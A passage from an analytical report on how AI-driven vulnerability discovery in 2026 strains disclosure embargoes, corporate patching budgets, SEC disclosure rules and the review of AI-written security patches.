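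The requests came after he had published the fix, so they are evidence about how quickly people read public changes. Scanners also send broadly similar requests to web servers all the time, so a count from the days before would have made the case stronger. The agent's success is closer to a test of the rumour claim, but he had given it the right piece of code as well as the type of flaw, while a stranger who hears only that "something is wrong with PHP" has millions of lines to search.

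Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws to exploit. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, and one (7%) without them. A hint clearly helps, but a CVE description contains much more than a rumour, and models have improved so much since then that the 7% is out of date. He adds that attacks now begin, on average, seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018–19. The average attack first came before the patch in 2024, when models were not yet good at this work, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

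The PHP leak tested Madhavapeddy's argument on a larger scale, but less cleanly. Thousands of people knew from the afternoon of 20 October that PHP had two critical flaws, and some of them had seen Calif's video. Suspicious requests reached OffSeq seven hours later, but the foundation found no working exploit among those circulating that evening. A private one may have existed, as Amazon's record from 17 October suggests. The public evidence fits a weaker version of the argument, in which a rumour prompts attackers to start work at once but a difficult flaw can still take more than a day to exploit.

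Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, had reached a similar conclusion from the maintainers' side in June. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argued that secrecy matters less when attackers can ask their own model for the same flaws. Valsorda also points out that attackers probably face the same backlog of unchecked findings as defenders. This makes a leak more valuable to them, because they learn which part of the backlog to search first. Willison (2026) and Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passed on Madhavapeddy's warning, and Willison added that open-source communities need new processes.

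### What an exploit now costs

Research on Google's Chrome browser gives an idea of how long a difficult attack still takes to develop. In August 2026 the security company XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws so that opening a web page could start another program on a Windows computer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that such an attack would have taken a team of four about six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first attempt with AI took two months, and the August attack took six days.

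The company's press release, carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), says that one researcher worked with AI agents and used about $40,000 of computing. Google paid a reward of $250,000. At an assumed $20,000 per person per month, the old team would have cost $480,000 to $720,000. Including the researcher's six days, the new cost is about $45,000, less than a tenth of that.

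These are XBOW's own figures, and the company sells automated security testing. The six days exclude what its staff had learned from the earlier attempt and the time they had spent building their tools. An inexperienced criminal with $40,000 would probably not get the same result. But the attack certainly worked, because Google reproduced it and paid for it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) shows that XBOW did not need a secret model. XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, also concludes that lower-severity flaws can be dangerous in combination. A team that postpones every minor patch could therefore leave an attacker all the flaws needed for an attack.

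Google fixed the three flaws, and nobody had used them against Chrome's users. The fixes were much easier to distribute than PHP's. Chrome downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart the browser to run the new version, but many people delay this by leaving the browser open for weeks. Madhavapeddy notes that Google has been working on ways to get small fixes to users more directly, but the OCaml developers can't do the same because they don't control the computers that run their software.

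### Shorter embargoes and faster releases

Some developers have given up on long embargoes. In April Willy Tarreau (2026), an open-source maintainer, wrote that embargoes now work against security because they leave users exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. He merges a fix quickly, leaves unnecessary details out of its public description and issues a release. Other maintainers want to treat every flaw found with AI as public knowledge from the start. Curl already accepts open reports of less serious flaws.

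Leaving out the details gains little time. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a Linux kernel flaw for which a researcher published a working exploit in May, five days before the embargo was due to end. The developers had published the fix without calling it a security fix, but a well-known security researcher linked to it without comment, and that was enough of a clue. The useful part of Tarreau's method is therefore the quick release, which shortens the time when the fix is public but users can't yet install it.

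A faster release can still go wrong if a project stops testing properly. Someone on the same mailing list wondered whether projects would abandon releases and tell users to run the latest code. Tarreau (2026) objected that stable versions give users software that changes little and let developers take risks in the version they are still working on.

Open Source Security (2026) declared in May that the age of embargoes was over and that anyone building software must expect critical flaws without notice. Part of its argument is that a project whose code is everywhere can't work out whom to warn, and that every company will insist on being on the list. PHP's experience supports this, since the trouble on 20 and 21 October came from a forum user, an auditor and a distributor, who all already had the information and didn't need an AI agent to find the flaw.

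Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, draws the opposite conclusion from a leak in November. Space Rogue's employer, the security company Semgrep, had used its advance notice of a different flaw to prepare protection for customers. Another company then disclosed the flaw about six hours early, before there was a patch. In Space Rogue's view, embargoes work when people keep their word, and companies that break them for publicity should lose the others' trust. Excluding such companies from future warnings would be a sensible penalty, though it would not have stopped the forum user in the PHP case.

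Shorter deadlines would have been risky for PHP. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, so a 30-day limit, like the one Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January, would have expired on 10 September. A 14-day extension would have ended on 24 September, almost four weeks before PHP released the fix. Publishing then would have left most of the world's websites with a publicly known critical flaw and no patch. But keeping the flaw secret for 71 days also looks risky, even though Calif and OpenAI were both examining PHP because of the same programme, which makes this case a poor guide to how often unrelated teams find the same flaw. Three organisations had found it within two weeks, two of them on the same day.

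PHP could most usefully shorten the last stage, when the fix exists and distributors have copies. Before then, only PHP's developers and the companies that had reported the flaw needed to know about it. If PHP sent distributors the finished patch a day or two before release, they would have less time to leak it, but also less time to build and test their packages. Distributors that can build a package within hours would lose little. Slower ones would leave their users waiting for a fix after the flaw became public, so the shorter notice would work only if those distributors sped up.

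## Bank of America: the cost of fixing and what companies told investors

Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, brought in 1,000 outside contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help its own staff fix software flaws that AI models could find. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave the number on 14 October, when the bank published its third-quarter results. He also mentioned a cost of a couple of hundred million dollars, but that figure includes unrelated work, and the bank has not said how much. Some readers mistook the whole sum for the cost of defending a bank against AI.

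### A thousand contractors

Colliander (2026), in *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen*, reports that Moynihan called the work "Mythos remediation" on a conference call with stock analysts that day. He then told the business channel CNBC in an interview that the contractors were still at the bank in October, working alongside the 3,000 people it already had in that area. According to CNBC, no large bank had previously said how many people and how much money it was using to protect itself against Mythos.

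CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) reports that he hired the contractors because he was worried the bank could not get through everything Mythos had found quickly enough. They were meant to relieve the initial pressure of fixing a very large number of flaws at once, and he did not expect to need them in the long run.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели заменить людей роботами, но пришлось нанять еще тысячу айтишников*, points out that Moynihan was talking about a new class of powerful models and did not attribute all of these flaws to Mythos, although several headlines do. The bank has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but it hasn't published how many flaws it found, which model found them, or how many it has fixed.

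The bank reviewed both its own code and its suppliers' software. Staff can fix the bank's own programs, but for a supplier's product they usually have to wait for the supplier's patch, then test and install it, as customers did with Microsoft's October update. Moynihan called all of this "patching," so nobody outside the bank can tell how many of the contractors were writing fixes and how many were installing suppliers' patches.

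Adding 1,000 people to a workforce of 3,000 increases it by a third. If the bank had only just been keeping up, and the newcomers worked as fast as the existing staff, it could handle a third more flaws without a growing backlog. The real gain was probably smaller at first, because contractors have to learn the bank's systems and someone has to teach them. Stucke's study of five organisations found that borrowing colleagues from other teams sometimes made no difference.

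Moynihan also told analysts that the bank had made its technology and engineering teams about 10% more efficient. If that gain applied to the 3,000 people who patch software, it would be equivalent to adding about 300 workers, less than a third of the number of contractors.

### What the money paid for

On the call, Moynihan said software repairs and work on anti-money-laundering rules together cost the bank "a couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter. He did not give a separate figure for either. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to monitor customers' transactions and report suspicious ones.

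News reports gave different figures for the spending. CBINEWS reported more than $200 million. Kobie (2026), *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reported hundreds of millions. The summary of Fadilpašić (2026), *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*, gave more than a hundred million and attributed it to the patching, without mentioning that the money also paid for something else. All three figures are compatible with Moynihan's imprecise wording.

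The cost Moynihan gave must refer to the work of improving the bank's money-laundering controls, because it is too small to include the fines regulators imposed that week. On 13 October FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, fined the bank about $1.2 billion, which is about six times his figure. A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), imposed a $750 million penalty, which Antipov says counts towards the $1.2 billion.

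Colliander links the higher compliance costs to the fine. This is doubtful because the quarter had ended two weeks before regulators announced the fine. Kline (2026) reports in *Bank of America's new disclosure highlights compliance risk* that the bank had been under an OCC order about its controls since 2024, and that order is a more likely reason for work done between July and September. The compliance work may therefore have been a long-running cost and a substantial share of the total.

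The cost per contractor depends on how much of the $200 million was spent on the 1,000 contractors, which is unknown. If all of it was, each contractor cost $200,000 for three months' work, or $800,000 a year. The table shows how much this figure changes with the contractors' share of the spending. The shares are invented, and $200 million stands in for "a couple hundred million plus".

| Share spent on money-laundering work | Left for software | Per contractor | Per person, all 4,000 |
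|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| A quarter | $150 million | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| Half | $100 million | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Three quarters | $50 million | $50,000 | $12,500 |

Even the correct share would not show what a contractor was paid. Software repair also involves test equipment, licences and payments to suppliers, and the figure may include the salaries of the 3,000 employees. If 1,000 contractors each worked 520 hours in a quarter, they would cost about $62 million at $120 an hour, or $104 million at $200 an hour. At either rate, a good part of the $200 million would have gone on something else.

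The figure probably excludes the employees' salaries. If each of the 3,000 employees cost the bank $50,000 a quarter, they would cost $150 million in total. Adding contractors at $120 an hour would bring that to $212 million, leaving nothing for the money-laundering work unless "plus" meant a good deal more. Moynihan was therefore more likely describing extra spending than the full cost of patching, which would be higher but can't be calculated from what he said.

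A cost per flaw would be more useful to other companies, because they could multiply it by their own backlog, but calculating it requires the number of flaws. The third-quarter figure also leaves out whatever the bank paid the contractors between April and June.

The $200 million is manageable for Bank of America. The bank earned $6.541 billion in the quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Bank Of America Corporation Reports Decline In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026), so the sum is about 3% of its quarterly profit, without adjusting for tax. Its shares fell by as much as 8% on 14 October, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about patching, because profit had dropped 17% from a year earlier. CBINEWS attributes the drop in profit to the settlement with FinCEN.

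Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, thinks most organisations could not fund a response on this scale. Smaller companies would not need 1,000 people, because they run less software, but some of the work is the same whatever the company's size. A firm with 50 computers has to read about the same Windows flaws as one with 50,000, and has fewer people to do it.

Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance, also asks who should pay when the flaw is in a supplier's product. Many companies signed their contracts when such flaws were found slowly, and may have to pay costs they assumed the supplier would cover. In the bank's case, it isn't known whether any supplier contributed.

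### Will the cost fall?

Moynihan expects the spending to decline because the bank will have fewer holes to fix once it has closed the current ones. This reasoning fits an old program, in which a scanner eventually runs out of flaws to find. A large bank has a lot of old code, so a surge followed by a decline is plausible. Faridi (2026) notes in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* that the bank took the contractors on as consultants, outside its permanent headcount. Companies normally staff temporary jobs this way, so the bank seems to have acted on the same expectation.

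However, the bank keeps writing new code and installing new products, and better models may find flaws that Mythos missed. Its suppliers were still releasing larger updates in the autumn than in the spring. The contractors had arrived by the end of June and were still there in mid-October, so the surge had lasted at least three and a half months. Moynihan did not say when they would leave.

A lower figure in a later quarter would not prove him right, because the money-laundering work might have become cheaper while software repair cost as much as before, or the bank might have spent less by fixing fewer flaws. To test the forecast, investors would need the cost of software repair alone, the number of contractors, and the number of unfixed flaws.

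Moynihan presented the cost alongside the bank's gains from AI. He expects about 130 internal AI projects to bring in $250 million to $300 million in 2026 and about $700 million by the end of 2027. At $200 million a quarter, the cost would be $800 million a year, more than the savings forecast for 2027. Colliander's conclusion that the savings could eventually exceed the cost of defence compares a year's savings with one quarter's spending. The savings would exceed the cost only if the cost falls or if a fair part of it was for anti-money-laundering work. The savings and the cost are also largely independent, since the bank would have needed to fix its old flaws even without its own AI projects.

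### Figures, warnings, remarks and advertising

Investors receive several kinds of information from companies, and some are much more reliable than others.

| Kind of statement | Example | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | Third-quarter earnings of $6.541 billion | Follows accounting rules, but auditors examine only the annual accounts in full |
| Written warning | In August, Bank of America cautioned investors about possible money-laundering penalties | Often gives a risk without its size |
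| Spoken remark | "A couple hundred million plus" | Can be vague, and nobody audits it |
| Forecast | The cost of patching will decline | May be sincere and still wrong |
| Sales claim | A security vendor's estimate of the danger | The speaker profits if customers believe it |

The figures for Bank of America's patching are unaudited. Moynihan gave the cost and the number of contractors in spoken remarks. US law forbids executives to mislead investors even when speaking, so the remarks have some credibility, but "a couple hundred million plus" could mean $210 million or $290 million.

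Investors learned from the written warning about penalties in early August that a fine was possible, ten weeks before it came. The headcount in the bank's July results gave no similar indication of its patching effort, and would have misled an investor who used it to judge whether the bank needed more labour. MarketWatch's *Bank of America's stock reverses premarket decline* gives 211,304 employees at the end of June, slightly fewer than three months earlier. The bank had added 1,000 people to its patching work in those three months, but they were consultants and did not count as employees.

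Moynihan discussed the problem in general terms on 16 July, in a Bloomberg interview published as *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026). He described "a big change in the amount of work" and in how fast banks would have to deal with flaws. The contractors were already at the bank by then, but investors did not learn the number for another three months.

After Mythos launched, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the heads of the largest American banks to a crisis meeting, according to Colliander. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said the model was no cause for panic but had to be part of everyday risk management. Such remarks show that bank executives took the matter seriously, but they include no figures for flaws, staff or spending, so they can't show whether one bank was patching faster than another. Sewing's calm could mean that Deutsche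 Bank had fewer flaws, had already fixed them, or had not looked as hard for them.

Software vendors are just as difficult to compare, because a count of released fixes like Microsoft's doesn't show how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed. Security companies often say more about the size of the problem, but they also sell products to deal with it. Their measurements can still be good, as VulnCheck's were in several cases, but an estimate that appears only in an advertisement deserves less trust than one outsiders can check.

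The 19 October edition of *AI Weekly* advised readers to budget for repair before scanning. Its section on company filings covers companies' adoption of AI, not patching, so it is no evidence for or against that advice.

### What US rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what publicly traded companies tell investors in the United States. Its main cybersecurity rules, adopted in July 2023, cover incidents and risk management. They don't require a company to publish a list or count of its unfixed flaws.

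A company has to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through the company's information systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't normally meet this definition, however serious it is. If an intruder uses the flaw to copy customers' records, the company has an incident and must judge whether it is material. When the company reports an incident, it can leave out technical details about its vulnerabilities if publishing them would hinder its response.

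In its annual report, a company must describe how it identifies and manages cyber risks and who is responsible for them. It must also say whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. A company with a large backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities could meet the first requirement by accurately describing its scanning and patching process. It would also have to disclose the risk from the backlog if the backlog was likely to seriously damage the business.

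Older rules that cover every kind of risk and cost may matter more for patching. Companies must describe their main risks and report material changes to them each quarter. They must also discuss known trends that are likely to have a material effect on their results, and a steep rise in repair costs could be one. The threshold is high for a large bank. The SEC's staff accept 5% of an item such as profit as a first rough test of materiality, but not as a final one. For Bank of America, $200 million was about 3% of quarterly earnings. The same work might be material for a small software company, where a few million dollars could be most of the year's profit.

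A company can also get into trouble for a misleading statement about a flaw, even if it had no duty to mention the flaw. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, which insures property buyers against defects in their legal ownership, about $490,000. A journalist had alerted the company in May 2019 that it had left more than 800 million document images exposed on the internet. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier but had failed to fix it as company policy required, and nobody told the senior executives this before the company made its public statements. The SEC fined First American for lacking a reliable way to get such information to the people who wrote its disclosures, not for having a backlog.

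That case matters to any company whose scanner produces thousands of findings, because inflated severity ratings like Claude's can hide the flaw executives need to know about.

In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Engineers fixed the bug, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let part of the case go ahead, because a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. The court did not decide whether Alphabet had misled them. Google later agreed to pay $350 million to settle, without having to admit wrongdoing.

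The closest precedent for a remediation gap is the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian spies used to reach its customers in 2020. The SEC sued in 2023, citing an internal document from September 2020 in which staff warned that the company was finding security issues faster than engineers could resolve them. The SEC argued that SolarWinds had given investors only general warnings while it knew of specific problems. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim about those general warnings, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

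Part of the judge's reasoning was that too much detail could help attackers. A company-wide total like Anthropic's would avoid most of that danger. But after SolarWinds, a company's lawyers have little reason to recommend more than a careful general warning, which looks much the same whether the company has 50 unfixed flaws or 5,000.

### How far filings can measure the gap

Accounting makes the problem worse, because a company normally records the cost of maintaining software when someone does the work. An unfixed flaw therefore adds no repair cost to the accounts. Suppose two companies each confirm 1,000 flaws in a quarter, and each repair costs $5,000. If the first company fixes 900 and the second fixes 100, the first records $4.5 million in repair costs and the second records $500,000.

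| Invented company | Flaws confirmed | Fixed | Repair cost in the accounts | Remediation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 900 | $4.5 million | 100 |
| Second | 1,000 | 100 | $0.5 million | 900 |

The second company's gap is nine times as large, but its expense is one ninth as much, so an investor who ranked the two by repair cost would think the first had the bigger problem. Bank of America's spending is ambiguous in the same way. It may have had more flaws than other banks, or it may have fixed them faster, in which case a bank that spent nothing extra might be at greater risk.

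Even the expense is hard to find, because income statements group costs under broad headings such as pay, technology and professional fees. The cost of a contractor who patches software could fall under either of the last two, alongside unrelated work. Delayed products are even harder to see, because a company can move its engineers from new features to repairs without spending more. PostgreSQL's developers made this shift publicly. A listed company that did the same might report normal costs and, a year later, slightly lower sales.

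Many of the people with the largest backlogs don't file with the SEC. Curl, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel have no shareholders, and the 4,458 unpatched reports in Anthropic's November count are in open-source software. Listed companies use much of that software, but their accounts don't show the reported flaws that volunteers have yet to fix, even if the companies' products depend on the software.

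Statements to investors are more useful as evidence that a company changed its behavior. Moynihan's remarks show more directly than any scanner's count of suspected flaws that a large bank could not get through its findings fast enough with 3,000 people, and that it paid for 1,000 more for at least one full quarter. If the bank's next results listed the software cost separately and gave the number of contractors still working, they would help show whether the surge was temporary. Measuring the gap would also take the number of flaws confirmed and the number fixed in the same quarter, and the SEC's rules don't require companies to report either.

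## AI-written fixes: what automated patching can and cannot do

Bank of America hired people to fix flaws that AI models could find. The models can also write fixes, and by 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered tools for this. Showing that a patch is right is much harder than showing that a tool has produced one. A wrong patch can be worse than none, because people stop working on a flaw once they think it is fixed.

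### From a crash to a proposed patch

An automated patching system usually starts with a test case that triggers the flaw, such as a file that crashes the program. The system runs the test case and records where the program failed. A language model then looks for the cause, which may be elsewhere in the code, and drafts a change. The system builds the changed program, runs the project's own tests and reruns the original test case. If a step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. When a draft passes every check, the system submits it, ideally for a person to review.

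In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied seven systems that all used some version of this loop. Two also briefly ran a fuzzer on the patched program to look for related crashes, and three asked a language model to judge the patch. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes another precaution, undoing the patch to confirm that the attack works again. This helps show that the patch, rather than an accident in the test setup, stopped the attack.

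These checks can still miss a bad patch. Suppose a photo program uses a routine that copies text from a picture file into a 100-character space without checking the text's length. A fuzzer finds that a 5,000-character caption crashes the program. The routine also copies the photographer's name. One patch rejects long captions before they reach the routine. Another makes the routine keep only the first 50 characters of any text, and a third makes it reject any text over 100 characters.

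| Test | Refuse long captions | Keep 50 characters | Refuse any text over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack: 5,000-character caption | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Project's own test: 20-character caption | Works | Works | Works |
| New attack: 5,000-character name | Still crashes | Stopped | Stopped |
| Valid 80-character caption | Works | Loses 30 characters | Works |

A system with only the first two tests would accept all three patches, even though the first leaves the cause in place and the second damages captions that used to work. The last two tests would catch these mistakes, but someone has to think of them.

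### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented early test of automated patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks based on real open-source software. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

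The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. A correct patch earned up to six points and a working attack up to two, and late answers lost up to half their points. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

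The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. DARPA then paid the teams to use their systems on important software, and they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA's most quoted figure is about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a working attack, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure covers finding the flaws and several teams working on the same ones, but not the two years people spent building the systems.

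Reliability decided much of the result. The winner, Team Atlanta, gained most of its lead after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three. The final was therefore a demanding test of engineering, but its scores are a weaker measure of how well a language model can repair code.

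### What experts found in the patches

Zhang and colleagues measured repair more directly by giving two simpler agents a working attack for each of the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, which specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Each agent had three runs, and the researchers counted a flaw as patched if any run succeeded. Two reviewers then examined the patches that passed the automatic checks.

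| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks but slightly worse with the reviewers, so the automatic score did not show which agent was more useful. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. One fixed a crash in image software but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak.

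The experiment's two agents used $341 of language-model time, and reviewing their patches took two person-weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review cost $8,000, or 23 times as much as the drafts.

The contest systems also submitted wrong patches. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, but two other teams got fewer than a third right, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Another team, Shellphish, submitted no incorrect patches. It submitted fewer patches than the leaders and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, which may have helped.

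Team Atlanta has since tested newer agents in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* and reports steady progress. It ran each configuration only once because a person had to check every patch that passed the tests. The study keeps a separate category for patches that pass every test but are still wrong, so such patches remained a problem.

Other 2026 studies judge correctness similarly. *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of tests for flaws in Python programs, separately counts patches that stop the attack, those that also pass the project's tests, and those that experts consider correct after comparing them with the human fix. Expert review is a better standard than the tests, but it is not exact. The experts' agreement before discussion was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), eight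 graduate students with security research experience judged whether a patch removed the cause or only the symptom.

The system in *The History Is the Detector* patched all 23 flaws by the before-and-after attack test, but that test is the weakest standard, so the perfect score proves little. Only 11 of the flaws were in an independent project, and the paper says the result doesn't measure whether the patches are correct or whether a maintainer would accept them.

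The most pessimistic result came in August from the password-manager company 1Password. According to CyberScoop, its researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws, including the Linux flaw Copy Fail. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that on average 26% of the patches fixed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the program. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* adds that about 37.5% of the patches that stopped the original flaw were fragile, because they relied on defensive checks and left the underlying weakness in place.

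The 26% is not a good estimate of how often AI patches fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard cases and gave the models a mixture of right and wrong information to test how bad advice affects a patch. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the study had no human baseline and that its automatic grader was wrong about one time in three. It points out that maintainers' own fixes for two of the programs were also faulty: the Linux developers released one with a counting error, and the developers of the web server freenginx released one that let a visitor crash the server. Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI on patching, also says the study misrepresents AI patching. The company has a commercial interest, but the missing baseline is a real weakness.

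A study of ordinary programming by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, shows why approval rates for AI-written changes need a human baseline. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects and would not have accepted many that passed automatic tests. They also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. If they had approved 50% of an AI tool's changes, the tool would have reached about 74% of the human approval rate. The same correction would make most of the security results look better, though nobody knows by how much.

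### What the companies' tools have delivered

Companies' patching figures can't be ranked because some companies count proposed changes, while others count fixes that maintainers have accepted or released.

| Source of the figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CodeMender, six months to October 2025 | 72 | Security fixes that open-source projects accepted |
| Patch the Planet, first week, June 2026 | 64 | Proposed changes |
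| Patch the Planet, first week, June 2026 | 37 | Proposed changes that projects accepted |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June 2026 | More than 70,000 | Findings that people marked as fixed |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June 2026 | More than 500,000 | Findings that software judged to be fixed |
| Anthropic's dashboard, 2 November 2026 | 629 | Reported flaws with a released patch, whoever wrote it |

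TechRadar's article *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* quotes the CodeMender figure from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At that time, researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the service now attaches a tested patch to some of its reports on memory errors in C and C++ programs. Projects can opt out, and Google withholds patches from those that restrict AI-written code.

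Google's engineers are reviewing each of these patches as a temporary measure during the trial. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. If Google stops its own reviews before the patches are reliable, maintainers will have to do that work. The announcement gives no count of patches accepted since July.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck. Its largest number, 500,000 fixed findings, is the hardest to interpret because software decided which findings were fixed, and a finding can disappear when a programmer deletes or rewrites the code for another reason. The 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed are better evidence, but they are spread across more than 30,000 codebases, about two in each, and may include minor problems. OpenAI doesn't say how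 many of the fixes its model wrote.

Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that later uncovered PHP's critical flaw, gives a clearer view of how often projects accept proposed changes. In its first week, engineers from Trail of Bits worked with maintainers of 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the projects had accepted 37 of 64 proposed changes (58%). The rest were still open, so the final rate could be higher. Many of the changes were new tests, scanning tools or features, and Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been security fixes. Its running list (2026) also includes eight fixes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote themselves after receiving private reports, all within hours.

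The engineers checked the findings and patches before maintainers saw them, so these results show what models can do with expert supervision, not what would happen if a model sent its drafts directly to the same projects.

Anthropic also has a tool that suggests patches, Claude Code Security, which it-daily mentioned in March. Open-source projects had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or 12%. Maintainers may have written many of those patches, so the figure does not measure how well Claude writes patches. It is a better indication of user protection than the other figures, because the projects had released the fixes.

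### Could AI drafts close the gap?

Optimists argue that each part of the work now takes less effort. In June an OpenAI model built a set of fuzzing tests in under a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. Better tests catch more wrong patches before a person sees them. Trail of Bits also finds that simple AI tools can remove most duplicate reports, and that a project can greatly reduce false alarms by writing down what it considers a vulnerability. People also make mistakes in patches, so a tool only has to be as good as the maintainer.

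But Haas and other maintainers point out that someone still has to review a drafted fix. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Those few developers would have to review every patch for such a project, even if a model can write a hundred overnight.

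The invented project from the first section shows how much the quality of AI drafts matters. Its maintainers have 40 hours a week and receive 24 reports with good test cases, which together take six hours to check. Eighteen of the reports describe real flaws, and each fix takes four hours to write. In this version of the example, every real flaw comes with an AI draft that takes one hour to review, and the maintainers write the fix themselves if the draft is wrong.

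| Wrong drafts out of 18 | Checking reports | Reviewing drafts | Writing replacements | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 40 |
| 7 | 6 | 18 | 28 | 52 |

If every draft is correct, the maintainers have 16 hours of the week left for the old backlog. If four of the 18 drafts are wrong (22%), they have no time left for it. With seven wrong drafts the backlog grows again, and seven in 18 is about the share of Claude Code's patches that reviewers rejected in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Newer models probably do better than that, and a maintainer can often repair a bad draft faster than writing a new one. Even with no wrong drafts, the maintainers would fall behind if each review took more than about an hour and 53 minutes.

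Better drafts would not speed up some fixes. PHP's security team had several drafts for its critical flaw, and the hard part was choosing which existing programs to put at risk. A model could have tested each draft against thousands of real programs to inform the choice, but the team would still have had to make it. Companies would still have needed time to test and install the release.

AI is therefore likely to reduce the backlog first at companies that own their code, have thorough tests and employ people to review changes. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks under roughly those conditions. Old open-source projects with few reviewers will benefit more slowly unless someone else pays for the review, as OpenAI does in Patch the Planet.

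### Proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof could replace part of the reviewing and testing. Testing can try only some of a program's possible inputs. An input of just eight characters has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would take nearly 600,000 years to try them all. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. It used to take experts years, so few projects used it.

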